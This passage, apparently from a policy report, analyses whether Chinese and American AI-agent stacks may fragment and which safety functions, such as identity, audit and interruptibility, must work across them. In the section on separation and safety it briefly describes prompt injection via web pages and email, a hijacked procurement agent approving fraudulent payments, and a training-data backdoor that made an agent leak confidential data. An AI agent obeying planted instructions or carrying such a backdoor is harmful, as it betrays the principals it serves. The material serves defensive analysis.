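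This would be harder for an agent. Many rely on a model in a foreign company's data centre, so a government can disable every copy at once by blocking a few addresses. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already provide for technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese law. Rules on where data may go could also block part of a job. The Shanghai firm's purchasing agent might be allowed to discuss sensors with an American supplier but not to send the supplier the names of the employees who will use them.

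The designer notices when a page does not load and knows which phone to pick up. An agent with a fixed set of tools may just fail. A more resourceful one might get around the filter, which could cause its principal to break a law they had meant to obey. An approved list would restrict agents even more. Nine hundred services may cover banking, taxis and groceries, but much of an agent's value comes from using tools that nobody thought to list.

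### A rival core protocol or root

A deeper split would replace the parts that every network shares. One of these is the root of the domain-name system, a short list that records who runs each ending, such as .com or .ru. ICANN, a non-profit based in California, coordinates it. Anyone with a few servers can publish a rival root, and Drake and colleagues listed as a possibility that a significant one could emerge. If two popular roots disagreed, the same web address could lead to different sites depending on which root a user's provider used. Few providers would want to confuse their customers this way, which gives them a reason to avoid rival roots.

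Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains, including .ru, and to arrange the shutdown of root servers on Russian soil. ICANN refused within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that ICANN had to remain neutral and that its policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domains on its own authority. Revoking .ru would have disrupted Russian independent media along with the state's websites, and it would have given every government that distrusts an American-based body a good reason to build its own root.

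The other shared part is the Internet Protocol (IP), which carries data between networks. In 2019 Huawei, two Chinese mobile operators and China's industry ministry proposed a successor called New IP at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. They argued that future uses such as remote surgery would need guaranteed delivery times and more flexible addresses. The IETF answered that engineers could extend the existing protocols to meet such needs and that replacing them would create isolated networks. Several Western governments feared that New IP would give states more control over traffic, and the UN agency never adopted it.

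Even with diplomatic support, the first country to adopt New IP would have had to keep the old protocol running to reach everyone else, so it would have paid for two systems and gained very little until others followed.

Both cases support Mueller. Russia's national address book is a partial exception, because it changes the answers for selected names inside Russia. It leaves all other names to the shared system, so it is more a set of local changes to that system than a second system.

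Agents have no shared root directory of their own, as internet domain names do. A2A locates an agent through an address on its provider's website, so it relies on the internet's root, while China's identity codes come from separate registration providers. Two such registries could run indefinitely without recognising each other. If a government wanted a rival's agents deleted, there would be no equivalent of ICANN to refuse, and a government that controlled the registry could delete them itself.

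### Closed commercial platforms

In July 1999 Microsoft released an instant messenger whose users could exchange messages with people on AOL's much larger service. AOL changed its servers to block them, Microsoft's engineers found a way around the block, and the two companies repeated this for months before Microsoft gave up. The two programs could evidently exchange messages and no law forbade it, but AOL did not want to share its users. By contrast, online services such as CompuServe connected their mail systems to the internet around 1990, and email remains open to every provider today.

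Connected household and industrial devices mostly followed the messaging pattern. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026) write in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, "Fragmentation was not an accident. It was a business model." Each manufacturer sold its own platform, and making the platforms work together was often the largest cost in a project. They see agent protocols starting to fragment in the same way, with many coming from corporate platforms. They worry most about agents in robots, vehicles and medical equipment. A model may be out of date within weeks, but the machine that contains it, and any protocol its makers chose in a hurry, can stay in service for decades.

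Closed platforms lasted because their owners could close them without anyone's consent. The platforms did not break the underlying internet, and their owners did not want to break it because customers use it to reach the platforms.

WeChat's resistance to ByteDance's phone assistant and Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity both closely resemble AOL's conduct in 1999. The biggest shops and messaging services in China are Chinese, and most of those in the United States are American. If each platform admits only its own agents and those of a few partners, their separate commercial decisions could create something close to a national border, even though neither WeChat nor Amazon was trying to divide the world into national blocs.

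### Export controls and procurement bans

Governments can also split a market by deciding what companies may sell abroad and what officials may buy. The internet precedents for this are weaker, because such rules tended to make products worse without disconnecting anyone.

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so American companies sold foreigners web browsers with much shorter keys. These browsers could still connect to American websites, because the two machines used the best encryption that both supported, but the connections were less secure. In 2015, long after the restrictions had ended, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

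China fell back on government procurement to support WAPI. Gao reports that in December 2005 three ministries told government buyers to give priority to Chinese wireless technology. This gave WAPI a protected market, but one too small to change what everybody else bought.

Both measures may affect agents more. Chip controls limit how many agents a country can run and how capable they are, though the agents can still exchange messages. Restricting access to models comes closer to a split, because an agent that loses its model stops working. On the buying side, Australia and Texas banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot from government devices in early 2025. Such a ban spreads when it reaches contractors, because a company that sells to both a government and private customers may remove the banned model for both rather than maintain two versions of its agent.

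### Who gains from refusing to connect

Economists have a fairly simple account of why AOL kept its rival out while email providers connected. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, assume that a customer will pay some basic amount for a product plus an extra amount that grows with the number of people on its network. Crémer, Rey and Tirole (1999), in *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet*, added the quality of the connection between two networks. In their version, the benefit that a user gets from other people is

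v(n_own + θ·n_other)

Here n_own is the number of users on the user's own network, and n_other is the number on the other network. v is the value of being able to reach these users, and θ is the quality of the connection between the networks, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

Suppose one network has 70 users and the other has 30, and v is linear, so each reachable user adds one unit of benefit. With a perfect connection, every user gets 100 units. With no connection, each user of the larger network gets 70, a loss of 30, and each user of the smaller one gets 30, a loss of 70.

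When a network of 70 people and a network of 30 disconnect, both sides lose the same total number of connections. Seventy people each lose contact with 30 others, and thirty people each lose contact with 70, which is 2,100 either way. The larger network benefits by attracting new customers, because a newcomer who could have reached 100 people through either network now has to choose between reaching 70 and reaching 30.

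Refusing to connect makes both networks less attractive but hurts the smaller one more, so the larger network's owner has to weigh the two effects. Either owner can limit the connection, because it is only as good as the worse of its two ends. Crémer and colleagues show that if connecting costs nothing, the smaller network's owner always wants a perfect connection. The larger network's owner also wants one if its lead is modest, but wants no connection at all if its lead is big enough.

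Their equations show roughly how big a network must be to gain from refusing to connect. In one illustrative case, there are as many new customers to win as existing ones under contract, v is 0.25, and serving a new customer costs half the most anyone would pay for the bare service. If the networks connect, each signs up a third of the new customers and the remaining third join neither. If a network with 70% of the existing customers refuses, it signs up 35% of the new ones and its rival only 15%, so it gains by refusing. A network with 60% would sign up 30%, less than it would get by connecting. In this example, a network needs more than two-thirds of existing customers to gain from refusing, but other values would change that threshold.

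In real markets, refusing to connect with rivals may be less profitable than the model of Crémer and colleagues suggests. They had advised GTE, a telecommunications company, on the merger of two large internet carriers, the sort of merger that looks dangerous in their model. *Interconnection Incentives of a Large Network Facing Multiple Rivals* extends the model to any number of competitors and finds that a market share above one half is necessary but not sufficient for refusal to be profitable. Refusal can even drive customers away from the largest network. Economides thought refusal was very unlikely to be profitable for companies that carry long-distance internet traffic, partly because their customers could connect to several carriers at once. Crémer and colleagues considered that possibility and found that their main results held.

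A common standard needs the consent of everyone who adopts it, as Katz and Shapiro point out, but one firm can build a gateway, or adapter, alone. The smaller network has more to gain from an adapter, so it will usually be the one to build it. If an adapter connected the networks of 70 and 30 users at a quality of 0.8, their users' benefits would be 94 and 86, and the larger network's advantage with newcomers would shrink from 40 to 8.

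The larger network may then spend money to block the adapter. AOL did this with software, and Katz and Shapiro mention firms that went to court. In their model, blocking is not always bad for society, since part of what the adapter's builder gains is customers taken from its rival. Still, Farrell and Klemperer conclude from a wide survey of this research that firms probably choose incompatibility too often.

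The model fits much of what agent companies have done. WeChat has an enormous lead in China and shuts outsiders out. Anthropic and Google compete with several rivals of roughly equal size, and they gave their protocols to a foundation that anyone can join. The model also explains why China might promote GB/Z 185 in Southeast Asia, where the series has hardly any users and needs connections, while Chinese platforms stay closed at home.

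The model is poor at predicting what governments will do. WAPI started with almost no users, so the model implies that China should have wanted compatibility above all, but China demanded the opposite. The government cared about security and domestic industry as well as how many people a user could reach. The model can estimate how much a government will lose by refusing compatibility, but whether the government will accept that loss is a political question.

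### How far the comparison holds

Agents lack the common starting point that made the internet so hard to split. Mueller dates IP's victory over its competitors to the early 1990s. Every later attempt at separation had to pull people out of a system that already connected them to everyone else, which is why New IP failed. Agents have no single system of names or identities, so a country that builds its own would not lose access to a universal one. In that respect, agents are more like the computer networks of the 1980s than today's internet, and Mueller's optimism does not necessarily apply to them.

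However, agents run on top of the internet, which would stay intact if agent stacks split. The Shanghai purchasing agent could still fill in the order form on the American supplier's public website or send an email, a fallback that developers in the 1980s didn't have.

Language models also make it easier to translate between systems. A model can often work out an unfamiliar message format from its documentation, and it can write much of the code for an adapter. Technical differences between software agents should therefore be easier to overcome than those between rival chat programs in 1999. Robots and medical devices are likely exceptions, for the reasons Morabito and Tatipamula give.

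This makes a purely technical split rather unlikely. American companies are building products on Chinese models, and Chinese companies are offering services through MCP. That is hard to reconcile with the argument in *The AI Triad* (Lin, Hua and Ying, 2026) that differences in the design of American, Chinese and European AI systems are already making it harder for them to work together. The paper's point about diverging laws is stronger, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* also treats incompatible national rules as a settled fact. The most likely split is therefore one in which agents could easily exchange messages, but registries, laws and platform owners stop them.

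### Signs that a split is under way

New protocols are poor evidence of a split, because companies propose them all the time and most go unused. A lawsuit between two American companies, or a quarrel between two Chinese ones, says little about national blocs. Events that take away a connection people already use, or make it illegal, would be much better evidence:

- China makes agent registration compulsory and does not accept any foreign credential in its place. The text of the mandatory standard due by the end of 2027 may be the earliest chance to find out.
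- A large Chinese service such as Alipay closes its MCP connection. Keeping it open costs almost nothing, so closing it would suggest pressure from the government or a deliberate decision to leave.
- Network filters start to block agent traffic by protocol, as Russia's already do with common types of VPN.
- A government or a major platform stops blocking particular foreign agents and instead admits only those on an approved list.
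- The United States or the EU extends a ban on Chinese models from government offices to private companies, or the Linux Foundation excludes Chinese members from its work on agents.
- Chinese developers maintain their own version of MCP or A2A and stop adopting changes from the original.
- Multinational companies begin to run one agent for China and another for everywhere else, with employees copying information between them by hand.

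Some events would be evidence against a split. A bank or manufacturer might use a gateway between A2A and GB/Z 185 for real orders, or a Chinese registration provider might accept an identity check done in Europe. The identity check would be stronger evidence, because it would require one side to trust the other's institutions.

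## Which safety functions must still work between separate stacks?

If the Chinese and American stacks do split, some relief would be reasonable, because agents that never exchange messages cannot pass failures to each other that way. The argument that the two sides therefore might not need any shared safeguards is partly right, and anyone listing functions to share has to answer it first.

### Would separation make agents safer?

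Security engineers separate systems on purpose. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to isolate agents from each other to limit the damage when one fails. Six cyber security agencies from the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain) issued the guidance jointly in May 2026. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust whatever the agent produces. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions and approves payments that look legitimate in the logs.

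A border between national stacks would be a large wall of this kind, because a hijacked purchasing agent in Shanghai could not mislead an American sales agent that never reads its messages.

Separation might also keep the stacks from sharing the same weaknesses. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, warns that agents built on the same few models can make the same mistake at the same time. It cites the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading helped to briefly wipe about $1 trillion off US share values. If China and the United States used different models and software, a single flaw would be less likely to affect both.

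Open networks also need more infrastructure than closed ones. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) lists common protocols, registries, vetting of tools and some form of governance, most of which a single operator can handle internally. Attackers can target all of these. A victim could use a stop command that worked across borders, but so could a hostile government, which is a good reason to keep any shared baseline small.

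But isolation works only if somebody controls every way in. A company can do that for a few servers, whereas a country that blocked foreign agent protocols would still leave at least five other routes open.

The public web is the most obvious place where separate stacks meet. An attacker can plant text on a web page that an agent reads and mistakes for an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. Reid and colleagues describe an assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 injection attempts in 72 hours. The planted text can work on any agent that reads it, whichever protocols the agent uses.

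Email carries the same attack. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of a phishing message that persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

Payments also cross borders, and they are hard to reverse. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot alone reverse a commitment its agent has made to another organisation. By the time the Shanghai firm notices that it has bought 2,000 sensors, the supplier may have shipped them.

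Developers everywhere also download the same code libraries and agent tools, so a corrupted update to a popular tool can reach companies that have never dealt with each other. Open-weight models can spread hidden flaws in the same way. In one experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, researchers poisoned a small fraction of the examples used to train an agent's model. The resulting backdoor survived further training and made the agent leak confidential information more than 80% of the time.

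The last two routes also weaken the argument from diversity, because the two countries already share some models and the OpenClaw runtime. If the countries split on identity and law, they would still have these common weaknesses but would find it harder to warn each other about them.

Separation would probably still reduce the number of failures that cross the border, especially those that spread through direct messages between agents. The failures that did cross would be harder to trace, because a web form or an email usually contains less information about an agent than a credential does.

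### Experiments on interacting agents

Agents can fail as a group even when they share a goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coding agents. In the basic arrangement, the coding agents could not message each other. All nine agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The study tested five models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

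In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both on the test patients, because 28 of the 100 had sepsis and treatment cost $4,000, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget.

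The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview (the most capable model), 36 for Opus 4.7, and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap ranged from 3 to 17 points and was smallest for Mythos Preview.

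The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and leaves the overall result to others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it harmed patients, and fix it if they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they explained about 84% of it.

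That figure calls for some caution. The researchers used another AI model to label the behaviours, and that model had access to each run's final score, although it had to support every label with a quotation. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's files.

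Srinivasan and colleagues did not test links between companies or between national stacks. All their agents were cooperative, shared a workspace and used one developer's models. It seems plausible that responsibility also lapses between stacks. If it does, their remedy would be hard to apply, because nobody could give one agent authority over both the Shanghai firm's systems and the American supplier's.

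*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries* (2026) comes closer to that situation. Its agents served different principals and ran on different software (Claude Code, Codex or Cursor). Each agent had its own documents, tools and credentials, and could communicate with the others only through relayed messages. The study identifies 20 kinds of failure, including "zero verification", in which agents accept what other agents tell them without checking. But all three programs are American products, so this study did not test links between national stacks either.

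### A test for what to share

Since separation will not contain every failure, some functions have to work across the border. A function belongs in the shared baseline only if both of these statements are true:

- Its failure harms people outside the stack.
- The other side cannot protect itself without information or action from the stack where the failure began.

Some safety problems don't need a shared safeguard. An agent that wastes its principal's money on a useless subscription harms nobody abroad, so its own country can deal with it. Instructions planted on a web page can harm people abroad, but every operator can filter what its own agents read and limit what they do next.

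In the sensor order, the American supplier can partly protect itself, for instance by having a person confirm any order above 1,000 units. But it cannot know that the Shanghai firm asked for 200, and it cannot withdraw the sub-agent's permission to buy. Both the information and the withdrawal have to come from Shanghai.

Whether a company can protect itself depends partly on money. A large bank could screen every foreign agent that contacts it, while a small parts supplier probably could not. A sensible test is whether a competent operator could protect itself with the tools and services sold in its own stack. If inconvenience were enough to meet the test, almost every safety function would qualify.

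Two stacks that must share a safety function may not need the same software. Sometimes a shared meaning is enough. For example, both stacks might agree on what makes an order "authorised", record it in different formats and use a gateway to translate. They need a shared format when software has to act on a message immediately, or when translation would break a signature. Even with a shared format, Reid and colleagues note that two organisations can understand the same field, such as "deadline" or "authorised", differently.

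### The Singapore companion report

The most useful list of functions to apply the test to comes from the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities in AI safety. The report came out of a conference that Singapore organised in May, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, as well as the EU's AI Office and a Chinese government research academy. The contributor list includes no US government agency.

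A companion report on agents starts with hazards that other bodies had identified, including a Chinese standards committee and the Five Eyes agencies, and matches each hazard to a principle for reducing it. It then looks for these principles both in research and companies' accounts of their own practices and in laws, standards and official guidance. Where several sources independently arrived at the same principle, the report treats this as a sign of convergence.

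They call their findings exploratory because both the technology and the rules are new. They cover only risks specific to agents, and they leave out agents that pursue the wrong goals while working exactly as designed. They also say that the ten principles do not rule out harm to people who have nothing to do with an agent's operation, which is the kind of harm the test is about. The companion report is mostly guidance for developers and deploying organisations on how to manage agents, and it does not sort the principles by what rival stacks would need to share.

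### The ten principles put through the test

The sorting in this table is this reference's own analysis.

| Principle | What it requires | What the stacks must share | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent has only the permissions its current task needs. | Meaning | A seller cannot see a foreign agent's limits unless the other side states them in terms it understands. Each stack can enforce the limits in its own way. |
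| Traceable identity | People can establish which agent acted, and for whom. | Format | Only the agent's own side can vouch for it. The seller's software has to check the credential before it deals, and translation can break the signature. |
| Auditability | Authorised people can reconstruct what an agent did. | Meaning | Half of the evidence is abroad. Investigators can translate records later if both sides recorded the same kinds of event. |
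| Validated deployment | Operators test an agent before release, in proportion to its risk. | Nothing (local choice) | A company can limit what any untested foreign agent may do on its systems. |
| Adversarial resilience | An agent withstands attacks, and its operator can detect them and recover. | Nothing (local choice) | Each side can strengthen its own agents and treat everything from outside as untrusted. |
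| Multi-agent stability | Failures do not build up or spread as agents interact. | Meaning | Neither side can see a whole chain of failures that crosses the border. Current practice is too immature for a common format. |
| Runtime assurance | An agent in use still behaves as it did when approved. | Nothing (local choice) | Outsiders need a warning and a way to get the agent stopped, and do not need the monitoring data. |
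| Interruptibility | People can pause, stop or reverse an agent's actions. | Format | Only the side that runs the agent can shut it down, and a request may have to take effect before anyone has time to read it. |
| Legibility | People can understand why an agent acted. | Nothing (local choice) | An outsider can limit the damage by knowing what the agent did, without knowing its reasoning. |
| Human oversight | People make the decisions that matter most. | Nothing (local choice) | Either side can insist on human approval before it accepts a large order. |

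Five principles stay local, three need a shared meaning and two need a shared format. The local principles are still important. Poor testing in one country can hurt people in another, but those people's own companies and regulators have ways to limit the harm.

Validated deployment is the hardest function to classify. Reid and colleagues argue that no single organisation can properly evaluate a system that includes other organisations' agents, and they recommend joint tests. As a fallback, they suggest that a company build imitation counterparties and test its agent against those. They consider this less realistic, but it requires nothing from the other side. It is therefore probably enough for a minimum baseline, though it would not be enough for two countries that wanted their agents to run a power grid together.

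Warning outsiders about incidents also passes the test, but it is not one of the companion report's ten principles. The report only mentions incident response under several of them. When an operator discovers that its agent has been sending fraudulent orders abroad, the victims may not know about the orders and so cannot cancel them. Incident warnings therefore need at least a meaning that the separate stacks share.

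### Where official guidance agrees

The companion report finds the clearest agreement on least privilege. Singapore's guidance tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent. China's industry ministry advises against running agents with administrator rights, and US government work on tool use suggests different levels of trust for different settings. None of these recommendations is enforceable yet.

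On identity, Singapore wants organisations to track individual agents and establish who is accountable for each one. China plans registration platforms, and NIST is exploring how existing identity methods could apply to agents. The European evidence is weaker because the companion report relies on the AI Act's general transparency duty for high-risk systems.

Audit trails have the firmest legal basis because the AI Act has a logging rule for high-risk systems. China's AI safety framework also calls for operators to keep logs. The companion report describes a common baseline of automatic, comprehensive and tamper-evident records, but none of the official texts it quotes mentions tampering. There seems to be agreement that logs should exist, but less on how to protect them.

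Multi-agent stability is the least developed of these functions in practice. Officials in the United States, China and Singapore have all identified the problem, and some companies have partial answers. Anthropic limits how far an agent can pass work down a chain and how many agents can run at once. Tencent gives each agent its own kernel, the core of an operating system, so that one crash does not bring down the others. These measures work inside one company's system, so they would not help an American supplier detect that hundreds of Chinese purchasing agents were about to repeat the same mistake.

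### Two other sets of guidance

Reid and colleagues sort agent systems by how much governance their participants share. In the simplest case, one organisation governs every agent. In a federated system, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers on an online marketplace do. In an open environment, agents interact with unfamiliar parties, and no central authority can issue identities or order a shutdown.

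Two national stacks without an agreement would resemble the open environment, except that each government can make rules for the companies in its own stack. A single agreement between governments could therefore cover thousands of companies that would never have negotiated with each other.

The framework's recommendations for federated systems fit the test fairly well. Reid and colleagues propose shared identity infrastructure, a common vocabulary for terms such as "authorise payment", and compulsory incident reports to the other participants. They also propose a shared log, joint testing and monitoring of the whole population of agents, which go beyond the test. A marketplace can require all this as a condition of entry. Rival governments would have to agree on who ran the shared log. They could avoid that dispute by keeping separate records that investigators could match afterwards.

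The Five Eyes guidance covers many of the same topics from one organisation's point of view. It groups the risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The agencies want a cryptographic identity for every agent, unified logs of exchanges between agents, and human approval for actions with serious consequences. For now, they would use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

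The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to keep a trusted registry and refuse any agent that is not on it. If American companies followed this advice strictly, they would have to refuse a Chinese agent until an American registry accepted some proof of its identity. The guidance includes no procedure for accepting such proof. It asks organisations to align their controls with "allied agreements", which may help a Canadian agent but is unlikely to help a Chinese one.

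### Is agreement on paper worth anything?

Official documents can agree even when practices differ. The companion report draws heavily on companies' descriptions of their own products and did not audit whether those products worked as described. It also acknowledges that serious incidents still happen even though existing methods could have prevented many of them.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, is more hopeful. It argues that the major powers are converging on a short list of extreme risks, on testing powerful models before release and on reporting serious incidents promptly. But it concedes that these powers' legal instruments are "often incompatible", and the American testing scheme it describes is voluntary. Because the piece is about dangerous models, it says little about whether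 one country would help another with a misbehaving purchasing agent.

Governments can also use the same word for different aims. "Traceable" could mean that an agent's owner can follow it, that a customer can identify it, or that a government can look it up in a central register. Two governments might both endorse traceability and then refuse to give each other the information.

Agreement is also easiest on precautions that benefit the company taking them. A firm needs little persuading to limit its agent's permissions, because doing so protects its own money. If it stops that agent because a foreign company has complained, the firm bears the cost and someone else gets most of the benefit. Broad support for least privilege is therefore poor evidence that anyone would honour a foreign stop request.

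The documents still help with functions that need only a shared meaning. Agreeing on definitions is a large part of that work, and Chinese and Western experts have started on it. Identity and stopping need working software and an institution that responds. A Chinese credential that an American company accepts for a real order, or a joint drill in which one side stops an agent at the other's request, would be much better evidence that these functions work between stacks than another set of principles.

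## How could an agent from one stack be identified and traced in another?

The American supplier that receives the order for 2,000 sensors may want to know whether it dealt with the same agent last month, who is responsible for the agent, and whether the agent is what it claims to be. An agent identifier is a unique, checkable label for an agent or for one running copy of it. The supplier can rarely learn all three things from a single identifier.

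The supplier can recognise a returning customer without knowing its name. It needs only a stable label and proof that the agent still holds the same secret key. To recover the cost of a mistaken order, the supplier must be able to trace the agent to a person or company within a court's jurisdiction. If the agent claims to be the buyer for a well-known manufacturer, the supplier needs confirmation from someone who has checked that claim. Wibowo and Polyzos point out that an agent can call itself a "Financial Advisor" to attract business. They would accept that description only with a credential from a recognised financial authority, so the supplier's decision would depend on whether it trusts the issuer.

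*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains why agents are also harder to label than people. One configured agent can run as thousands of simultaneous processes, and anyone with a model's weights can copy them. A credential cannot guarantee behaviour, because the same model may respond differently to the same input, and an attacker can redirect an agent without touching its credentials. Many companies would struggle to tell which of their own agents had acted. The paper cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

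### China's identity codes

Under GB/Z 185, registration providers verify agents and issue their codes and credentials. Each code belongs to exactly one agent, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the provider can suspend, reactivate or revoke the identity. When two agents authenticate each other, the result helps determine what each may access.

*Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system with nearly the same five domains as the Chinese series. The draft, written at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, gives a rough idea of what an identity code might contain: the registration centre, the agent's provider, serial numbers for the agent and the running instance, and a check code. If the sub-agent in the sensor order were a copy of the purchasing agent, the two could share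 an agent number but have different instance numbers. A verification service, which an independent company may run, would confirm that a credential is genuine, in date and not revoked.

A Chinese supplier that accepts the registration provider can use the credential to confirm that this is the agent the provider registered. A code like the one in the draft would also lead back to the company that supplied the agent, which may not be the company using it. If the Shanghai firm rents its purchasing agent from a software company, the code may lead to the software company. The credential is weaker evidence for the agent's claims about itself, because the ministry does not explain what a provider checks before registering an agent.

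*ACPs* (2025), an earlier Chinese proposal, would more directly establish who is responsible for an agent. It derives an agent's identifier from its owner's digital identity or communication identifier, and suggests that telecom operators issue it. This could tie a person's agent to something like their phone number, which would help investigators but harm privacy.

Short-lived copies are a problem for any register, because a company may start hundreds of copies of an agent in the morning and delete them by lunch. A central register could probably keep up, since a prototype in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) handled more than 19,000 registrations a second, at an average of 58 milliseconds each. But a list of copies that no longer exist would be of little use to a foreign supplier. It would be simpler to register the agent once and let its operator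 number the copies. The supplier could then quote the full number in a complaint, and the operator would look up which copy it was. This works only if the operator kept the record and is honest about it.

### Signed web requests

ChatGPT's agent identifies itself to websites without any register of agents. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 internet standard also known as RFC 9421, which lets software sign parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth is a way of applying that standard to automated traffic. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes how the company uses it, and the process runs roughly like this:

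1. OpenAI keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key at a fixed address on ChatGPT's website.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs parts of the request with the private key. It adds three headers, which contain the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address of ChatGPT's website.
3. The website that receives the request gets the public key and checks the signature.

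The software developer Simon Willison captured one of these requests in August 2025. The signature covered the receiving website's name, the type of request, the page's path and the signer's address. It expired after an hour and included a number meant for a single use, so a website could reject a copied request.

However, it did not cover the body of the request, where an order form normally puts the quantity. If the Shanghai firm's agent had used the same settings, its signature would have shown who contacted the order page but not whether they asked for 200 sensors or 2,000. RFC 9421 lets a signer include a digest of the body, which anyone using it for orders should do.

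Both sides also have to follow the format exactly. The ticket seller SeatGeek lists mistakes that stop the check from working, such as adding a second pair of quotation marks around the signer's address.

A valid signature shows any website that the request came from OpenAI's systems and that nobody has changed the signed parts. This is better evidence than the label that browsers normally send, since the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the agent's requests can carry the label of an ordinary Chrome browser. But the signature doesn't identify the user. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* names OpenAI as the operator and adds that end users can control what the agent does. Willison's request and SeatGeek's code contain the same key identifier, so one key apparently serves many customers. A website therefore can't use the signature to recognise a returning customer's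 agent, and has to ask OpenAI who was behind an order.

Meunier and Major (2026), writing on behalf of Cloudflare and Google, set out the format for the method in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. An IETF working group adopted their draft on 1 September 2026, a step towards making the method a formal standard.

### When a valid signature means little

Even if the signature on the purchasing agent's Chinese credential is valid, the supplier knows only that the holder of some key issued it. A fraudster could invent a "Shanghai Agent Registry", create a key for it and issue itself a credential that passes the same mathematical check.

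To tell a genuine credential from the fraudster's, the supplier's software needs a list of trust anchors, the authorities or keys it accepts as starting points for checking identities. If no Chinese registration provider is on the list, the software cannot verify either credential.

Signed web requests partly avoid this problem because they rely on the web's certificate authorities, and browsers in both countries accept most of the same ones. A Chinese shop could check OpenAI's signature today without any agreement between governments. The shop might have trouble getting the key, since China blocks ChatGPT's website, but somebody could send it a copy.

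This shared anchor covers very little, though. As *InterSAGE* (2026) explains, a web certificate ties a key to a domain name but does not show who developed the agent, what code it runs or who operates it. An American supplier that already knew the Shanghai firm's website could use the certificate to recognise the firm's agent, but it would learn hardly anything from a signature from an unfamiliar domain, since a domain name costs a few dollars.

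*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* proposes a single "Agent Root" above all the registries. This would solve the technical problem, but China and the United States would have to agree on who ran the root. American companies have not agreed on common trust roots even among themselves. Otsuka and colleagues found that commercial identity products for agents use incompatible credential formats and trust roots.

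### Split-knowledge binding

A trusted credential does not have to reveal who owns the agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system in which a business can check that a verified person or company is behind an agent without learning which one. The paper calls this split-knowledge binding, because two government bodies each hold half of the link between the agent and its owner.

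| Body | What it holds | What it does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's true identity and a reference number for that person | Any record of the agent |
| State Information Center, which belongs to the economic planning agency | The same reference number, the agent's public key and its identifier | The person's true identity |
| China Internet Network Information Center, the national internet registry | The agent's address, which looks like an email address, and its public key | The reference number and the person's identity |
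| Websites and other businesses | Proofs from the agent's calls | The reference number and the person's identity |

A person proves their identity once to the Ministry of Public Security, in a check that includes a face scan. The ministry gives the State Information Center a reference number for that person that it uses with no other service, so other services cannot match the number against their own records. The Center then issues a credential for the person's agent. When a service requires accountability, the agent uses the credential to prove that it has a verified owner, and the service keeps the proof.

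To trace an agent, a legal authority first orders the State Information Center to hand over the reference number. It then orders the Ministry of Public Security to match the number to a name. Only the legal authority sees both records, and a thief who stole only one of the databases could not link an agent to a named person.

In the sensor order, the owner is a company, so the market regulator's register of organisations would take the ministry's place. A trace would reach the Shanghai firm but might stop there. Sub-agents that use the same connection software as their parent also share its key, so the records could not show whether the parent or its sub-agent had ordered the 2,000 sensors. The supplier could not start a trace itself, because He and colleagues deliberately require victims to go through a legal authority. Any private route would also be open to businesses that wanted to unmask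 their customers.

Using the system is voluntary under current law. The paper appeared in July 2026, before a public launch planned for the third quarter, so it contains no evidence about how often people use tracing or what they use it for. The team built and runs the system, and a company headed by He has a stake in the operator. They still discuss the system's weaknesses at length, and most of the objections below come from their paper.

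### Tracing and repression

A government that can trace a fraudster's agent can also trace a dissident's. Dividing the tracing process between two agencies does not prevent this in China, because the state can compel both and no technical control blocks an improper request. Neither agency notifies the person being traced. Each may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to look for abuse. The State Information Center can also link all of one person's agents into a single profile, and needs only the ministry's help to identify that person.

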